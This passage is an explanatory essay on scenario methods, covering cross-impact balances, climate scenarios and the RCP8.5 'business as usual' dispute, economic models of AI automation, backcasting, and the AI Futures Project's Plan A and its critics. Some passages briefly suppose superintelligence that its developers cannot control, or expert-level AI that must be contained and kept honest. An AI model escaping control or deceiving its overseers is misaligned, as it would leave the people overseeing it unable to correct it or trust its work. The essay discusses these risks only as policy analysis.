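Two scenarios are internally consistent. In one, many firms compete under loose control and progress is fast. In the other, a few firms operate under tight control and progress is slow.

When a factor has more than two states, each state gets its own total. Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, give the general rule. For a scenario z, the total for state l of factor j is

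θⱼ(l) = Σ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l),

where zᵢ is the state of factor i in the scenario, Cᵢⱼ is the score for its effect on factor j, and the sum runs over all the other factors. The scenario is consistent if, for every factor, no other state has a higher total than the one in the scenario. A tie counts as consistent.

Analysts can also start with a combination that fails and repeatedly move every factor to the state that the others favour. Fast-tight-few becomes slow-tight-few in one step, slow-loose-many becomes fast-loose-many, and both then stop changing. The other four failed combinations end up alternating forever between fast-tight-many and slow-loose-few. They alternate because the procedure changes all the factors at once, which real governments and companies don't do.

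"Consistent" therefore has a stricter meaning here than in morphological analysis. Fast progress with tight control and few firms is possible, and could last for years after a new law while approval procedures slowly took effect. Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* describes the method as a way to find "possible stable futures", and a combination that fails the test is better understood as unstable than as impossible. The focus on stable futures is a serious limit for AI, because a regulator may need to prepare most for an unstable period. Ross and Ross acknowledge that the standard method doesn't model sudden breaks from one regime to another.

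### What one changed number can do

Suppose another expert argues that tight control would speed up progress, because the government would give a few approved firms chips, electricity and public money. The team changes the effect of tight control on "fast" from −2 to +2 and nothing else. The total for "fast" in a world of tight control and few firms is now +2 − 1 = +1, so fast-tight-few becomes consistent and slow-tight-few becomes inconsistent. If the team had changed the effect to +1 instead, the total would be zero and both scenarios would be consistent.

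That one judgment determines whether the scenario set includes a slow controlled world or a fast one. This disagreement is large, but smaller ones can also matter. If the team keeps the original scores but lowers the effect of few firms on tight control from +2 to 0, slow-tight-few also fails, leaving only one consistent world.

Analysts can measure this fragility by randomly altering the scores and counting how often a scenario remains consistent. Ross and Ross ask for a confidence rating with each score and convert it into a standard deviation, from 0.2 for the most confident judgments to 1.5 for the least. If the errors on every score in the invented table were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2, slow-tight-few would almost always remain consistent. At 1.5, it would remain consistent only about 43 percent of the time, even though the two tables above would be the same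 in both cases.

### The older climate scenarios

The best-known use of cross-impact balances to check existing scenarios concerns climate change. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science, published emissions scenarios based on four main storylines about population, economic growth and technology. Experts had written the storylines without formally testing their consistency. Schweizer and Kriegler (2012), in *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*, used cross-impact balances to score all four and compared them with a very large number of other combinations of the same elements.

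The four storylines varied widely in internal consistency. The comparison also showed that the published set underrepresented one type of consistent future, in which development depends heavily on carbon. This omission matters more than the low consistency scores. A low-scoring storyline could still happen despite its conflicting forces, but people who relied on the set had too few high-carbon futures to examine. The finding depends on scores that the two researchers had to assign to causal links, and different scores might have ranked the storylines differently. Still, it shows that experienced authors can neglect a type of future that a systematic search finds.

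### Guesses in a table

Critics object that formal methods put guesses in tables, where a score of +2 looks like a measurement. After a computer has processed hundreds of such scores, readers may forget that each one is a judgment a few people agreed on. Ritchey warns of "false resolution", a finer scale than anyone's knowledge can support, and normally uses only three grades: possible, possible but doubtful, and impossible.

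Defenders can answer that a storyline written by intuition contains just as many guesses but doesn't list them. With a table, a critic can find the number for the effect of control on pace, change it and rerun the analysis. This is a good answer when the table is small and the team has written down its reasons, as Ritchey insists it do during the session, before people forget them.

The answer is weaker for large tables. Ross and Ross studied Germany's energy transition with 15 factors of three states each, which requires 1,890 scores. They had a single language model play a panel of five experts who debated and agreed on the scores, and they kept more than 250,000 words of transcripts. Anyone can look up the argument for a particular score, but few people will read all the transcripts. Because one model played all five experts, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among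 five people who reached their views separately.

Ross and Ross also caution that a scenario can pass the test and still not make a coherent story. For slow-tight-few, for example, somebody still has to explain which government acted, why the smaller firms gave up and what happened to their engineers. If a team can't agree whether control slows progress, it can run the analysis under each assumption and write a scenario from each result.

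## Stories linked to numerical models, with climate as the main case

A cross-impact table can show that fast AI progress and loose control fit together, but not how many people would lose their jobs or how much electricity the data centres would need. Planners who want amounts as well as causes link their scenarios to numerical models. The best-known way is story-and-simulation, a method from environmental research that the Dutch environmental agency PBL credits to Joseph Alcamo's 2001 work. Stakeholders and experts write storylines, modellers turn them into inputs and run their models, and the group corrects the stories using the results, then repeats the cycle.

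In *The Story- and Simulation approach*, Onigkeit, Alcamo and Luebkert-Alcamo (2011) describe the approach's use in planning for the Jordan River region, where they expected climate change, population growth and new lifestyles to widen the gap between water supply and demand. Suppose a storyline for such a region has cities growing quickly while farming holds steady. The modellers translate "quickly" into a 3 percent annual rise in urban water use. Their model then shows demand overtaking supply in 2040, which was not in the story. The group has to decide whether the government in the story rations water, builds desalination plants or pays farmers to stop irrigating. Each choice changes the model's inputs, so the modellers run it again.

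The story covers matters that a water model has no equations for, such as whether farmers are powerful enough to block rationing. The model tracks quantities, so it can be used to catch a story that allocates the same water twice.

The method's weak point is translating the story into numbers. If the story says urban demand grows "quickly", that could mean 2 or 3 percent a year. Over 30 years, demand would multiply by 1.8 at the lower rate and 2.4 at the higher. The groups can run both rates, but readers of the final graph may never learn that there was a choice. Parts of the story that match no variable in the model get no numbers, however important they are. The Stockholm Environment Institute observes that the method seems designed for projects that already have a model, which makes such omissions more likely.

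### From storylines to pathways and back

Climate researchers have linked stories to models on a larger scale than anyone else. They start with assumptions about population, economic growth and technology. Integrated assessment models, which simulate the economy, energy and land use, use these assumptions to project greenhouse gas emissions. Climate models then calculate the resulting warming.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) used a "business as usual" scenario in its first report, in 1990. It dropped the idea in its emissions scenarios of 2000, whose consistency Schweizer and Kriegler later tested. According to *How Climate Scenarios Lost Touch With Reality* (Pielke and Ritchie, 2021), the 2000 report emphasised four scenarios so that nobody would take a middle one for the most likely future. The report also gave no probabilities, a decision that researchers still dispute.

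Working from stories to emissions to climate was slow because climate modellers had to wait for the other teams to finish. Researchers therefore started the next generation of scenarios at the emissions step. They picked four pathways from the hundreds of scenarios already published and named them after their radiative forcing in 2100, which is the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by human activity, measured in watts per square metre. These Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs) were RCP2.6, RCP4.5, RCP6.0 and RCP8.5. Climate modellers could use them immediately while other teams worked out what kinds of society might produce each one. Until those teams finished, the pathways had no common set of stories behind them, and the guidance warned users not to treat the differences between them as effects of policy.

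The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs) restored stories to climate scenarios in 2017. The five pathways are sustainability (SSP1), a middle road (SSP2), regional rivalry (SSP3), inequality (SSP4) and fossil-fuelled development (SSP5). Researchers combine each story with different levels of forcing. SSP1-2.6, for example, is the sustainable society with enough climate policy to hold forcing to 2.6 watts per square metre. Researchers can then compare how the same warming would affect a rich, cooperative world and a poor, divided one. Some combinations are hard to model. Pielke and Ritchie note that only a few models could reach 8.5 watts per square metre, and only with SSP5 and a restricted set of assumptions.

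The newest set has seven scenarios, named after their emissions. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, published the design in April 2026, and the emissions data followed on 1 September. CMIP7 is the seventh round of a project in which climate modelling centres around the world run the same experiments. Full results from those models will take longer, but Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, ran the data through a simple climate model:

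| Scenario | What happens | Story | Warming by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Governments roll back climate policy | SSP3 | 3.3°C |
| High-to-Low | High emissions until mid-century, then steep cuts | SSP5 | 2.8°C |
| Medium | Policies in force in 2025 continue | SSP2 | 2.9°C |
| Medium-to-Low | Stronger policy arrives late | SSP2 | 2.3°C |
| Low | Policy keeps warming likely below 2°C | SSP2 | 1.8°C |
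| Low-to-Negative | Warming overshoots 1.5°C, then large-scale carbon removal lowers it | SSP2 | 1.7°C |
| Very Low | The fastest plausible cuts | SSP1 | 1.6°C |

The previous set of scenarios ranged from 1.5°C to 4.7°C of warming. Van Vuuren and colleagues lowered the upper end because of cheaper renewable energy, existing climate policy and recent emissions. They raised the lower end because emissions did not fall after 2020 as the lowest scenarios had assumed. They require only that each scenario be plausible, and they warn readers not to treat the Medium scenario as the most likely.

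This set also shows that stories and numbers are only loosely linked. The modelling teams found that SSP3, a world of hostile blocs, and SSP5, a world of rapid growth, could produce similarly high emissions. They chose SSP3 for High because a divided world would find it harder to adapt, which makes its risks more interesting to study. The numbers can also change while the story stays the same, as when a 2024 update added a billion people to the middle road's population in 2100.

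Several teams could quantify each storyline, and the organisers then chose one version, the "marker", for climate modellers to use. The seven markers come from seven different integrated assessment models, so differences between High and Medium reflect both the models and the storylines. The database of alternative versions should help researchers separate these two effects.

### How RCP8.5 became "business as usual"

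RCP8.5's developers meant it to represent the high end of published scenarios without climate policy, at roughly the 90th percentile. *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* explains that this ranking does not imply a 10 percent chance of a worse outcome, because the scenarios were not designed to be equally likely. Detlef van Vuuren, a leading developer of climate scenarios, told McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in *Trump's false claims about the IPCC and 'RCP8.5' climate scenario*, that RCP8.5 had always been a "low-probability, high-risk scenario".

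Many researchers nevertheless called RCP8.5 business as usual. It was the only one of the four RCPs that served as a no-policy baseline, so researchers who wanted to show the benefits of climate policy were likely to choose it. It resembled the highest scenarios of earlier reports, which made results comparable across decades. Its large contrast with RCP2.6 also helped climate modellers distinguish the effect of emissions from natural variation. These were good reasons to use RCP8.5 in a climate model, but they were not evidence that it would happen. It also looked more realistic when it came out in 2011 than it did later, because global emissions had risen by 30 percent and coal use by nearly 50 percent over the previous decade.

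In January 2020 the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* that the business-as-usual story was misleading and that RCP8.5 was becoming less plausible every year. Pielke and Ritchie pointed out that RCP8.5 assumes coal use per person will grow sixfold by 2100, while energy agencies expected coal use to peak soon if it had not already. They counted almost 7,200 papers that used RCP8.5 between the start of 2020 and mid-June 2021. They called the misuse of scenarios one of this century's most significant failures of scientific integrity and compared it to breast cancer research that mistakenly used skin cancer cells.

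The replies in Issues in Science and Technology's *Climate Scenarios and Reality* rejected the accusation but criticised the label "business as usual". Chris Field and Marcia McNutt defended RCP8.5 as an accurate description of a fossil-fuelled future without climate policy, but admitted that the label was imprecise. A climate scientist at Columbia University and NASA called it sloppy wording, but was using RCP8.5 to study what happens as the planet passes successive temperature thresholds. Other NASA scientists objected that counting papers doesn't show whether their results depend on the scenario being realistic. This is a good defence of research on how the climate responds to heat, but not of a study that estimates flood damage in 2080 and presents RCP8.5 as the expected future. By 2022 the IPCC had stated, in a passage quoted by Climate Matters, that high-end scenarios are useful for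 exploring risks but should not be presented as typical business as usual.

Another defence was that RCP8.5 matched the record. *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* (Schwalm and colleagues, 2020) found that it agreed with total historical emissions to within 1 percent and was also the best match to emissions projected up to mid-century under current and stated policies. The agreement with history is weak evidence, because only fifteen years had passed since the pathways began in 2005 and a running total changes slowly even after annual emissions level off. McSweeney and colleagues report that annual emissions over the past decade have been closer to RCP4.5. A better argument for studying very high forcing is that warming may release carbon dioxide and methane, so forcing could reach that level with lower human emissions. That would justify studying the forcing level, but it would not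 make the coal boom any more likely.

Field and McNutt also argued that warnings about a high-emissions future had helped to bring about the policies and technologies that made it unlikely. If so, the scenario did not come true partly because the warnings worked. Hausfather's estimate gives this argument some support: real progress explains about 0.7°C of the roughly 1.7°C difference in warming between the old top scenario and the path of current policies. The rest reflects a baseline that was never especially likely.

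Years of calling RCP8.5 "business as usual" also had political consequences. In May 2026 President Trump announced that the UN's "top climate committee" had admitted its RCP8.5 projections were wrong. The IPCC had made no such admission, and RCP8.5 was not a prediction, but the label had made the claim easier to believe.

### What AI researchers can borrow

AI research has no equivalent of the seven shared scenarios. If one economist finds that AI will raise wages and another finds that it will lower them, they may disagree about economics or may have assumed different rates of AI progress. If both used a few common baselines, such as three paths for the share of work AI can do each year, readers could tell which. Researchers could also publish the data, as the climate teams do, so that others can rerun the analysis with one assumption changed.

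Separating scenarios from policies would also help, because an economist could then keep the path of AI progress fixed and compare a tax on computing with a retraining programme. This works less well for policies that alter the path, such as compulsory approval of large training runs. The baseline also needs to specify which year's policies it includes. The climate teams no longer use a baseline without climate policy, because so many policies now exist, and instead start from those in force in 2025. An AI baseline could likewise start from existing AI policies.

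Other parts of the climate framework don't transfer to AI. Climate models are based on shared physics, yet the range of warming for the High scenario is still 2.6°C to 4.4°C. No comparable theory connects the computing power used to train an AI model with the jobs it can do.

The climate process is also too slow for AI. In the previous round, going from emissions data to finished climate runs took from 2015 to 2020, so some of the projected years had passed before the results came out. Planning for the new round began at a meeting in June 2023, three months after OpenAI released GPT-4. If AI researchers had started a set of scenarios that month and followed the same schedule, they would have released their data in September 2026.

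The biggest difference between climate and AI scenarios is the role of feedback. Van Vuuren and colleagues asked modellers to leave out the damage that warming does to the economy, partly because other researchers add it later and would otherwise count it twice. The High scenario is therefore plausible only if one assumes that warming does no economic harm. Leaving feedback out of AI scenarios would remove one of the main things people want to know about, because AI could speed up its own development by doing research or by earning the money that funds it.

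### Wages in four AI futures

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, leave this feedback out of their main model and concentrate on wages. They divide all work into small tasks and rank them by how much computing a machine needs for each. Machines can do every task below a threshold, which rises exponentially. Some work always remains for people if human tasks can be endlessly complex, but machines eventually do everything if that complexity has a limit, perhaps because the brain's computing capacity is finite.

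The tasks are complements, so a shortage of one holds back the rest. With the value Korinek and Suh chose for this effect, their equation for total output simplifies to

Y = A / [Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²/L].

Y is output, A is productivity, K is capital (including computers), L is labour, and Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do. The equation holds as long as labour is scarce, meaning that Φ/(1 − Φ) is less than K/L. The wage is the extra output from a little more labour. The model starts with A = 0.5, L = 1, K = 4.6 and Φ = 0.608, and changing only Φ and K gives:

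| Share of tasks automated | Capital | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60.8% | 4.6 | 2.14 | 1.40 |
| 70% | 4.6 | 2.54 | 1.17 |
| 82.1% | 4.6 | 2.80 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 9.2 | 3.49 | 2.19 |

Wages depend on how fast automation advances relative to investment. If capital is fixed, automation raises output but pushes workers into fewer tasks, so their wage falls. Once automation reaches 82.1 percent, labour is no longer scarce, and a worker earns only as much as a unit of capital. But if capital doubles while automation reaches 70 percent, the wage rises well above its starting level.

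Korinek and Suh simulate four versions of the race. In "business as usual", machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, output grows by about 2 percent a year, and wages rise almost as fast. In two AGI scenarios, machines can do every task within 20 years in one and within 5 in the other, the range that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in May 2023. Wages collapse before automation is complete, after about three years in the faster case, while growth eventually reaches 18 percent a year. In the last scenario, a burst of automation is followed by a long tail of difficult tasks. Wages also collapse, but start to recover in about the ninth year, once enough capital has accumulated to make labour scarce again.

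The direction of these results is more informative than the numbers. In the model, long-run growth under full automation equals (A − ρ − δ)/η, where ρ is people's impatience to consume, δ is the rate at which capital wears out, and η is their aversion to risk. The chosen values give (0.5 − 0.04 − 0.1)/2, or 18 percent. The formula's only assumption about AI is that it can do every task. Lowering A from 0.5 to 0.4 would reduce growth to 13 percent, so the result depends on the number chosen, as it did with "quickly".

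Some results also change when the model includes more of the economy. If output depends partly on something in fixed supply, such as minerals, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual. If AI also automates research, all incomes can rise, and output may grow rapidly and without limit. Wages can keep growing even once machines can do everything, if society reserves enough jobs, such as priest and judge, for people.

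The name "business as usual" could mislead readers here as well. The scenario continues the average pace of the past century, and Korinek and Suh don't claim that it is the most likely future, but a reader who sees it beside an "aggressive" scenario could easily think they do.

### A model in which growth pays for AI

*GATE* (2025), a model from Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, includes the feedback from economic growth to AI investment. It has three linked parts. Spending on chips and research increases "effective compute", or computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Effective compute determines how many tasks AI can do and how many digital workers there are to do them. Automation then raises economic output, some of which pays for more chips and research.

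Users can change the assumptions on a website and compare the results. They can make automation abrupt or gradual, cap the size of training runs, or limit how fast chip production can expand. This is close to the story-and-simulation approach, with the reader taking the storyteller's role.

The default results are extreme. The podcast *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* highlighted a forecast of 23 percent growth in the world economy in 2027. Epoch AI reported that the model's optimal investment in AI for 2025 was $25 trillion. The five largest data-centre companies actually spent about $380 billion on capital projects that year, according to Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming*. That figure excludes other firms' investment in AI and includes some spending unrelated to AI, but adjusting for both would not close the gap.

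The gap comes largely from how the model makes decisions. In the model, a single planner invests on behalf of the whole world, knows in advance that AI will be able to do all work, and weighs the cost against total wages of about $50 trillion a year. Real companies compete with each other, have to borrow, and are unsure what AI will be able to do. Epoch AI acknowledged that some of the predictions were unrealistic, and attributed this partly to the assumption that AI can replace all human labour without robots or other equipment. It also noted that the model leaves out progress in technologies other than AI, which has the opposite effect.

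An optional setting makes the planner uncertain whether automation will stall. The true path still leads to full automation in every run, so users can study the effects of that doubt but can't test what would happen if AI stopped short of some kinds of work. The model also has no wages, prices or competing firms, so it is a poor guide to how workers would fare, which is where Korinek and Suh are most useful.

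RAND compares two extreme scenarios instead of choosing a single path: "Tool World", in which AI only assists people, and "Agent World", in which it can replace them completely. Across many simulations with randomly varied inputs, annual growth averaged 3.8 percentage points higher in Agent World. The median difference was 2.6 points, so a minority of runs with very fast growth raised the average. RAND presents the result as an upper bound on the benefits because Agent World assumes that advanced AI is safe and does what people want, which nobody has shown how to guarantee.

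Windfall Trust describes a different approach, a model that starts from projected spending by the same five companies ($755 billion in 2026 and $1.09 trillion in 2027) and calculates how large a boom would justify it. The model uses figures from company accounts and spending forecasts instead of guesses about automation. But it calculates the growth investors would need for their spending to pay off, and investors have overbuilt before, as with railways in the 1840s and fibre-optic cable in the 1990s.

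## Scenarios that work back from a wanted future

Backcasting starts from a wanted future and works back to the steps that would lead there. This produces a normative scenario, one that describes what ought to happen. Planners can reason this way about a whole society, just as Windfall Trust's model works backwards from the returns investors want.

The Canadian energy researcher John Robinson coined the term "energy backcasting" in 1982. He credited the American physicist Amory Lovins, who had used backward-looking analysis in the 1970s to design energy systems that relied less on fossil fuels and nuclear power. The Swedish researcher Karl Dreborg argued in 1996 that backcasting suits problems that dominant trends help cause, because extending those trends leads to the future people want to avoid.

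Unlike a utopia, a backcast needs a route from the present to the wanted future. It fails if its steps would not produce that future or if nobody could take them. It doesn't fail when events take another course, because it isn't a prediction. A plan also assigns each step to someone with the authority and money to carry it out, whereas a backcast can include a treaty that no government has proposed.

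### Finding the hardest step

Planners describe the future they want precisely enough to tell whether it has arrived, then list the conditions it needs. They work back from each condition to the present and look for the step that is hardest to reach.

Suppose the regulator in the earlier example wants every AI system in the country's hospitals to have passed an independent safety test by 2032. This requires trained testers, a law that stops hospitals from buying untested systems, and access to the systems themselves. Training has to start in 2030 for the testers to be ready, so parliament has to approve the money in 2029. The ministry has to start drafting the law in 2028 for it to be in force in time. Access is harder, because the developers are foreign and could leave such a small market. The regulator might need to form a larger market with neighbouring countries, and those talks would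 have to begin in 2027. A team that planned forwards from its own budget might not have noticed the need for these talks until 2031.

Choosing which future to aim for is a political decision. Patients, for example, might prefer faster access to new systems over more testing. PBL's *Building Bridges from the Present to Desired Futures* reports that a key difference among current approaches is how much prominence they give to the people affected.

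Working backwards from a wanted future makes the route look smoother than it is, because the writer looks only for events that lead there. The futurist Andy Hines describes a project that guarded against this. His team worked back from scenarios of 2090 to 2060 and then to 2035. They then forecast forwards from 2035 to 2060 and compared the results to check their plausibility.

The best-known backcast outside AI is *Net Zero by 2050*, which the International Energy Agency published in 2021. It works back from a world energy system with net-zero carbon dioxide emissions in 2050. Its more than 400 milestones include an end to sales of new petrol and diesel cars by 2035 and a worldwide electricity supply with no net emissions by 2040. By 2030 the world would have to install solar and wind power four times as fast as in 2020, then the record year. The hardest cuts came late, since almost half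 of the emission cuts in 2050 depended on technologies that were still prototypes or demonstrations. The scenario needed no new oil and gas fields beyond those already approved. Governments have approved more since, which makes the remaining steps harder but doesn't refute the scenario.

### Plan A

The most detailed normative scenario for advanced AI is *AI 2040*, known as Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published on 9 July 2026. In the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, superintelligence leads either to human extinction or to a permanent concentration of power. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) aimed for predictive accuracy in that scenario and told readers it was not a recommendation. Plan A is a recommendation, which Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) announced as what should happen rather than what will, though they consider it plausible enough to aim for.

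Plan A is meant to prevent an intelligence explosion, a runaway speed-up driven by AI-automated research. In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow down, which prevents an explosion that would have produced superintelligence in 2030. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes how they enforce the agreement without trusting each other. Inspectors control the supply of new AI chips and trace existing ones through customer records. The two countries then move the chips to licensed data centres, where each can check what the other is doing.

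Companies have to publish their AI research, which lets dozens of them catch up with the leaders, though customers' conversations are supposed to stay private. Governments also set a ceiling on AI's abilities and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they stop raising it at the level of the best human experts and use AI systems at that level to work on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably pursue what people intend.

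The last element is "mutually assured compute destruction". American data centres are in Mongolia and Chinese ones are in Canada, where the rival can destroy them. Their chips also stop working unless the rival keeps sending them permission. If the deal collapses, both sides are supposed to lose the computing power they have added since it began.

### Adopted by assumption, forecast from there

A pure backcast would start in 2040 and ask what has to come before. Plan A mostly runs forwards. Its writers assume that governments adopt the policies and then forecast the effects. Sorting the main events by that rule gives roughly this:

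| Date | Event | Recommended or forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | The United States offers a deal | Recommended, and assumed to happen |
| 2029 | China accepts | Forecast, given the offer |
| 2032–33 | Annual economic growth reaches about 85 percent | Forecast |
| Mid-2030s | Governments pause AI at the level of top experts | Recommended |
| 2036–37 | Only 8 percent of Americans still have jobs | Forecast |
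| 2040 | AI systems gain final say over matters such as nuclear weapons | Recommended, if alignment is solved |
| 2040 | Superintelligence | Neither, quite |

The last row is odd because the title refers to it, yet Alexander explains that superintelligence follows soon after the handover only "for narrative flow". He says people should give the AIs until 2100 if they need that long to be sure it is safe.

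One part of the reasoning does work backwards. The writers expect the deal to break down eventually, as arms-control treaties have. They also expect a secret project using the untraced chips to become dangerous after somewhat more than a decade, and better technology to make hidden training easier. Alignment work therefore has to be finished within a decade or two of 2029, which leads to a date like 2040.

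The forward method is useful for finding side effects. A writer describing 2036 must explain how people live without jobs, and in Plan A they receive a citizen's dividend that rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. But Plan A stipulates its hardest step, a president's decision to make the offer. Alexander says that America is wise "by narrative fiat" while its rivals have to behave believably. The story does give reasons for a change of mind, including a series of alarming AI releases and a 2028 election dominated by AI, but a backcast would have focused mostly on how the president reaches that decision.

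The whole argument rests on a handful of assumptions:

- Without a deal, superintelligence arrives within about ten years and its developers probably can't control it.
- The American government acts wisely for more than a decade, through several elections.
- China wants a deal because it is behind and expects to fall further behind.
- Inspectors can find about 98.5 percent of existing AI chips, and the technology to monitor data centres takes one or two years to develop.
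- People can keep expert-level AI systems contained and get honest alignment research out of them.
- AI and robots can replace nearly all human labour, quickly.

### Too many things have to go right

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, first thought that Plan A needed too many improbable things to go right. He then decided that this showed how hard the problem was, and that Plan A was the best plan available. Zvi Mowshowitz, who collected Hobbhahn's response and many others in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), adds that any real future will contain unlikely events.

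In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo said his team estimates a 5 to 20 percent chance that Plan A or something like it will happen. Even if it does, he put the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent. Together, these figures imply a 4 to 17 percent chance that the world takes this route and avoids catastrophe. He defended the proposal by arguing that people should recommend what would be good even when their audience probably won't listen.

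That is a fair defence of publishing the scenario but a weaker one of trying to carry it out, because a plan that fails halfway can leave the world worse off than if nobody had started. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the writers, thinks partial versions would still help, but the most detailed objection to Plan A concerns a case in which they might not.

### The dry tinder problem

In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson points out that the deal holds back software while computing power keeps growing. The world's stock of computing power rises about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project itself estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster, so four such increases would make it roughly 600 times faster (5⁴). If the deal collapsed in 2040, an explosion that would have taken a year could be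 over in less than a day.

The figure depends heavily on that factor of five. In *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further research, Thomas Larsen's (2026) best guess is that a tenfold cut in computing power would cause a sixfold slowdown, with an 80 percent range of 3.5 to 8. If the same factor applied to all four increases, the year would shrink to about two and a half days at the low end and two hours at the high end. A reader commenting on a repost of Davidson's essay objects that computing power can't shorten an experiment that takes a week. That makes a one-day explosion doubtful, but a much faster one would still be dangerous.

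The threat to destroy data centres is meant to solve this problem, but Davidson mainly worries that nobody would carry it out. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that attacks expects to suffer the same in return. Here, that fear would protect a country that cheats, because if the United States broke the deal, China could destroy the American data centres only by accepting the loss of its own. To stop a quick recovery, each side would also have to destroy the other's chip factories and robots, which by then make up most of the economy. Dave Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, adds that exposed data centres could tempt a government to strike first during a false alarm.

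Davidson would begin by stopping the growth of computing power and letting software improve slowly. If that proved unsafe, governments could build more data centres later, but they would be very reluctant to demolish existing ones. The drawbacks are that software leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do, and that larger models whose reasoning people can read are probably safer than smaller ones whose reasoning they can't. Davidson remains sympathetic to Plan A and leans only tentatively towards his alternative. Larsen accepts that a version that limits computing power might be easier to enforce, and wants someone to write it as a scenario.

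### Verification and disagreement

There are doubts about inspection beyond the 98.5 percent figure. Larsen writes that the team had different intuitions about secret projects and remains substantially uncertain about them. Inspectors would also have to detect violations quickly. If an intelligence explosion could finish within days, taking a week to confirm a violation would be too slow.

Even perfect inspection would not settle what to forbid. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* cites an episode in the story where a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after release. American regulators want a ban and Chinese regulators don't, so the two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until they agree. The essay objects that treaties exist to replace this kind of contest with a procedure. Radar can show that missiles are in the air, but the evidence that an AI project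 is dangerous might be the majority view of a divided panel of experts.

One of Plan A's writers replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose, would welcome a better design, and thought even a loose arrangement would be better than the present situation. This doesn't answer the essay's practical point, that neither government is likely to put its economy at a rival's mercy without knowing how the two would settle disputes. The writer did concede that if China catches up, or doesn't see that a gap of a few months could be fatal, the argument that it would want a deal is much weaker, though the United States would then have more reason to want one.

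### Whether the wanted future is wanted

A normative scenario can also fail because people don't want the future it works toward. The same essay objects that Plan A would let governments read almost everything people do with AI. The plan caps consumer use that is guaranteed to leave no records at the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips worldwide, compared with 100 billion for use without that guarantee. Plan A's writer replied that surveillance would be worse under most of the alternatives, and that the plan would still work with far more private use. If so, the objection applies more to the published version than to the idea.

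Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, objects that Plan A would give the state tools for repression. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* (2026) replies that the American government can already see into data centres if it wants to, and that Plan A would let the public see into them too. But a government that has to demand access case by case, and may lose in court, has less power than one with permanent monitoring equipment.

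Krier also complains that such stories blend description, prediction and recommendation. Richard Ngo, who was paid to critique the drafts, calls Plan A an "optimistic forecast" in which readers can't tell which parts the writers want and which they included for realism. He would prefer a slower handover to AI, and suggested removing the dates. In its reply to Krier, the team concedes that it wishes it had separated these better, and calls the problem inherent in the format. It published a supplement on its assumptions partly for this reason. Labeling each event, as in the table above, would also have helped.

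Much of the disagreement comes from different beliefs about AI. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, would side with the critics if he were confident that AI is a normal technology, and would be closer to Plan A if he were confident that superintelligence was coming in 2030. He is unsure, so he suggests that the two camps agree now on triggers, such as unemployment above 25 percent, that would make both more open to a slowdown. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honour such an agreement, since people have ignored earlier red lines.

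Kokotajlo has already changed one part of the route. By late July he thought the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. He thought Chinese progress depended largely on American progress, so slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones. The first step would then not need China's consent, though it would still need a willing American government.

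### Other positive visions

AI Pathways is a project of the Foresight Institute, a Californian non-profit that promotes new technologies. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers interviewed experts for it, then described two futures for 2035 without choosing between them. In one, people build powerful "tool AI" that stays under human control. The other follows "d/acc", Buterin's programme of decentralised technologies that favour defence over attack, such as better protection against pandemics and hacking. The institute's *Two new AI futures mapped out* presents both as starting points for criticism, "not predictions or endorsements".

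Presenting two futures makes the trade-offs easier to see. The institute also worked with the forecasting site Metaculus to publish questions about key milestones, so forecasters can judge individual steps without accepting the whole story. Plan A instead follows a single chain of decisions, in enough detail for Davidson to calculate what happens if the chain breaks.

*AI in 2035*, a hopeful narrative about a humane future with AI, starts from the view that superintelligence is very unlikely to come soon, so its wanted future doesn't need a treaty to delay it. Plan S, at the other extreme, is a complete halt to developing more capable AI. The AI Futures Project describes Plan S but doesn't recommend it, because it expects such a halt to be unstable. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who favours a halt, doubts that Plan A would work as written but thinks it might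 still produce evidence that persuades world leaders to stop.

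## How a month-by-month AI forecast is written

Plan A assumes some of its events and forecasts the rest, whereas every event in a narrative forecast is meant as a prediction. To write a narrative forecast, forecasters describe the first period as they expect it to go, treat that description as fact, and ask what would most likely happen next. They write the answer as the second period and repeat the process until they reach an ending.

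Suppose the entry for January has a company releasing a coding agent, an AI system that can program for a whole day without supervision. In the February entry, the writer has to take that agent as given and describe who buys it, how rivals respond and what the company's own programmers now do all day. Someone who makes separate predictions could expect AI to write most software in 2027 and programmers' jobs to look the same in 2028. A writer who has to explain how one year leads to the next is more likely to notice the conflict.

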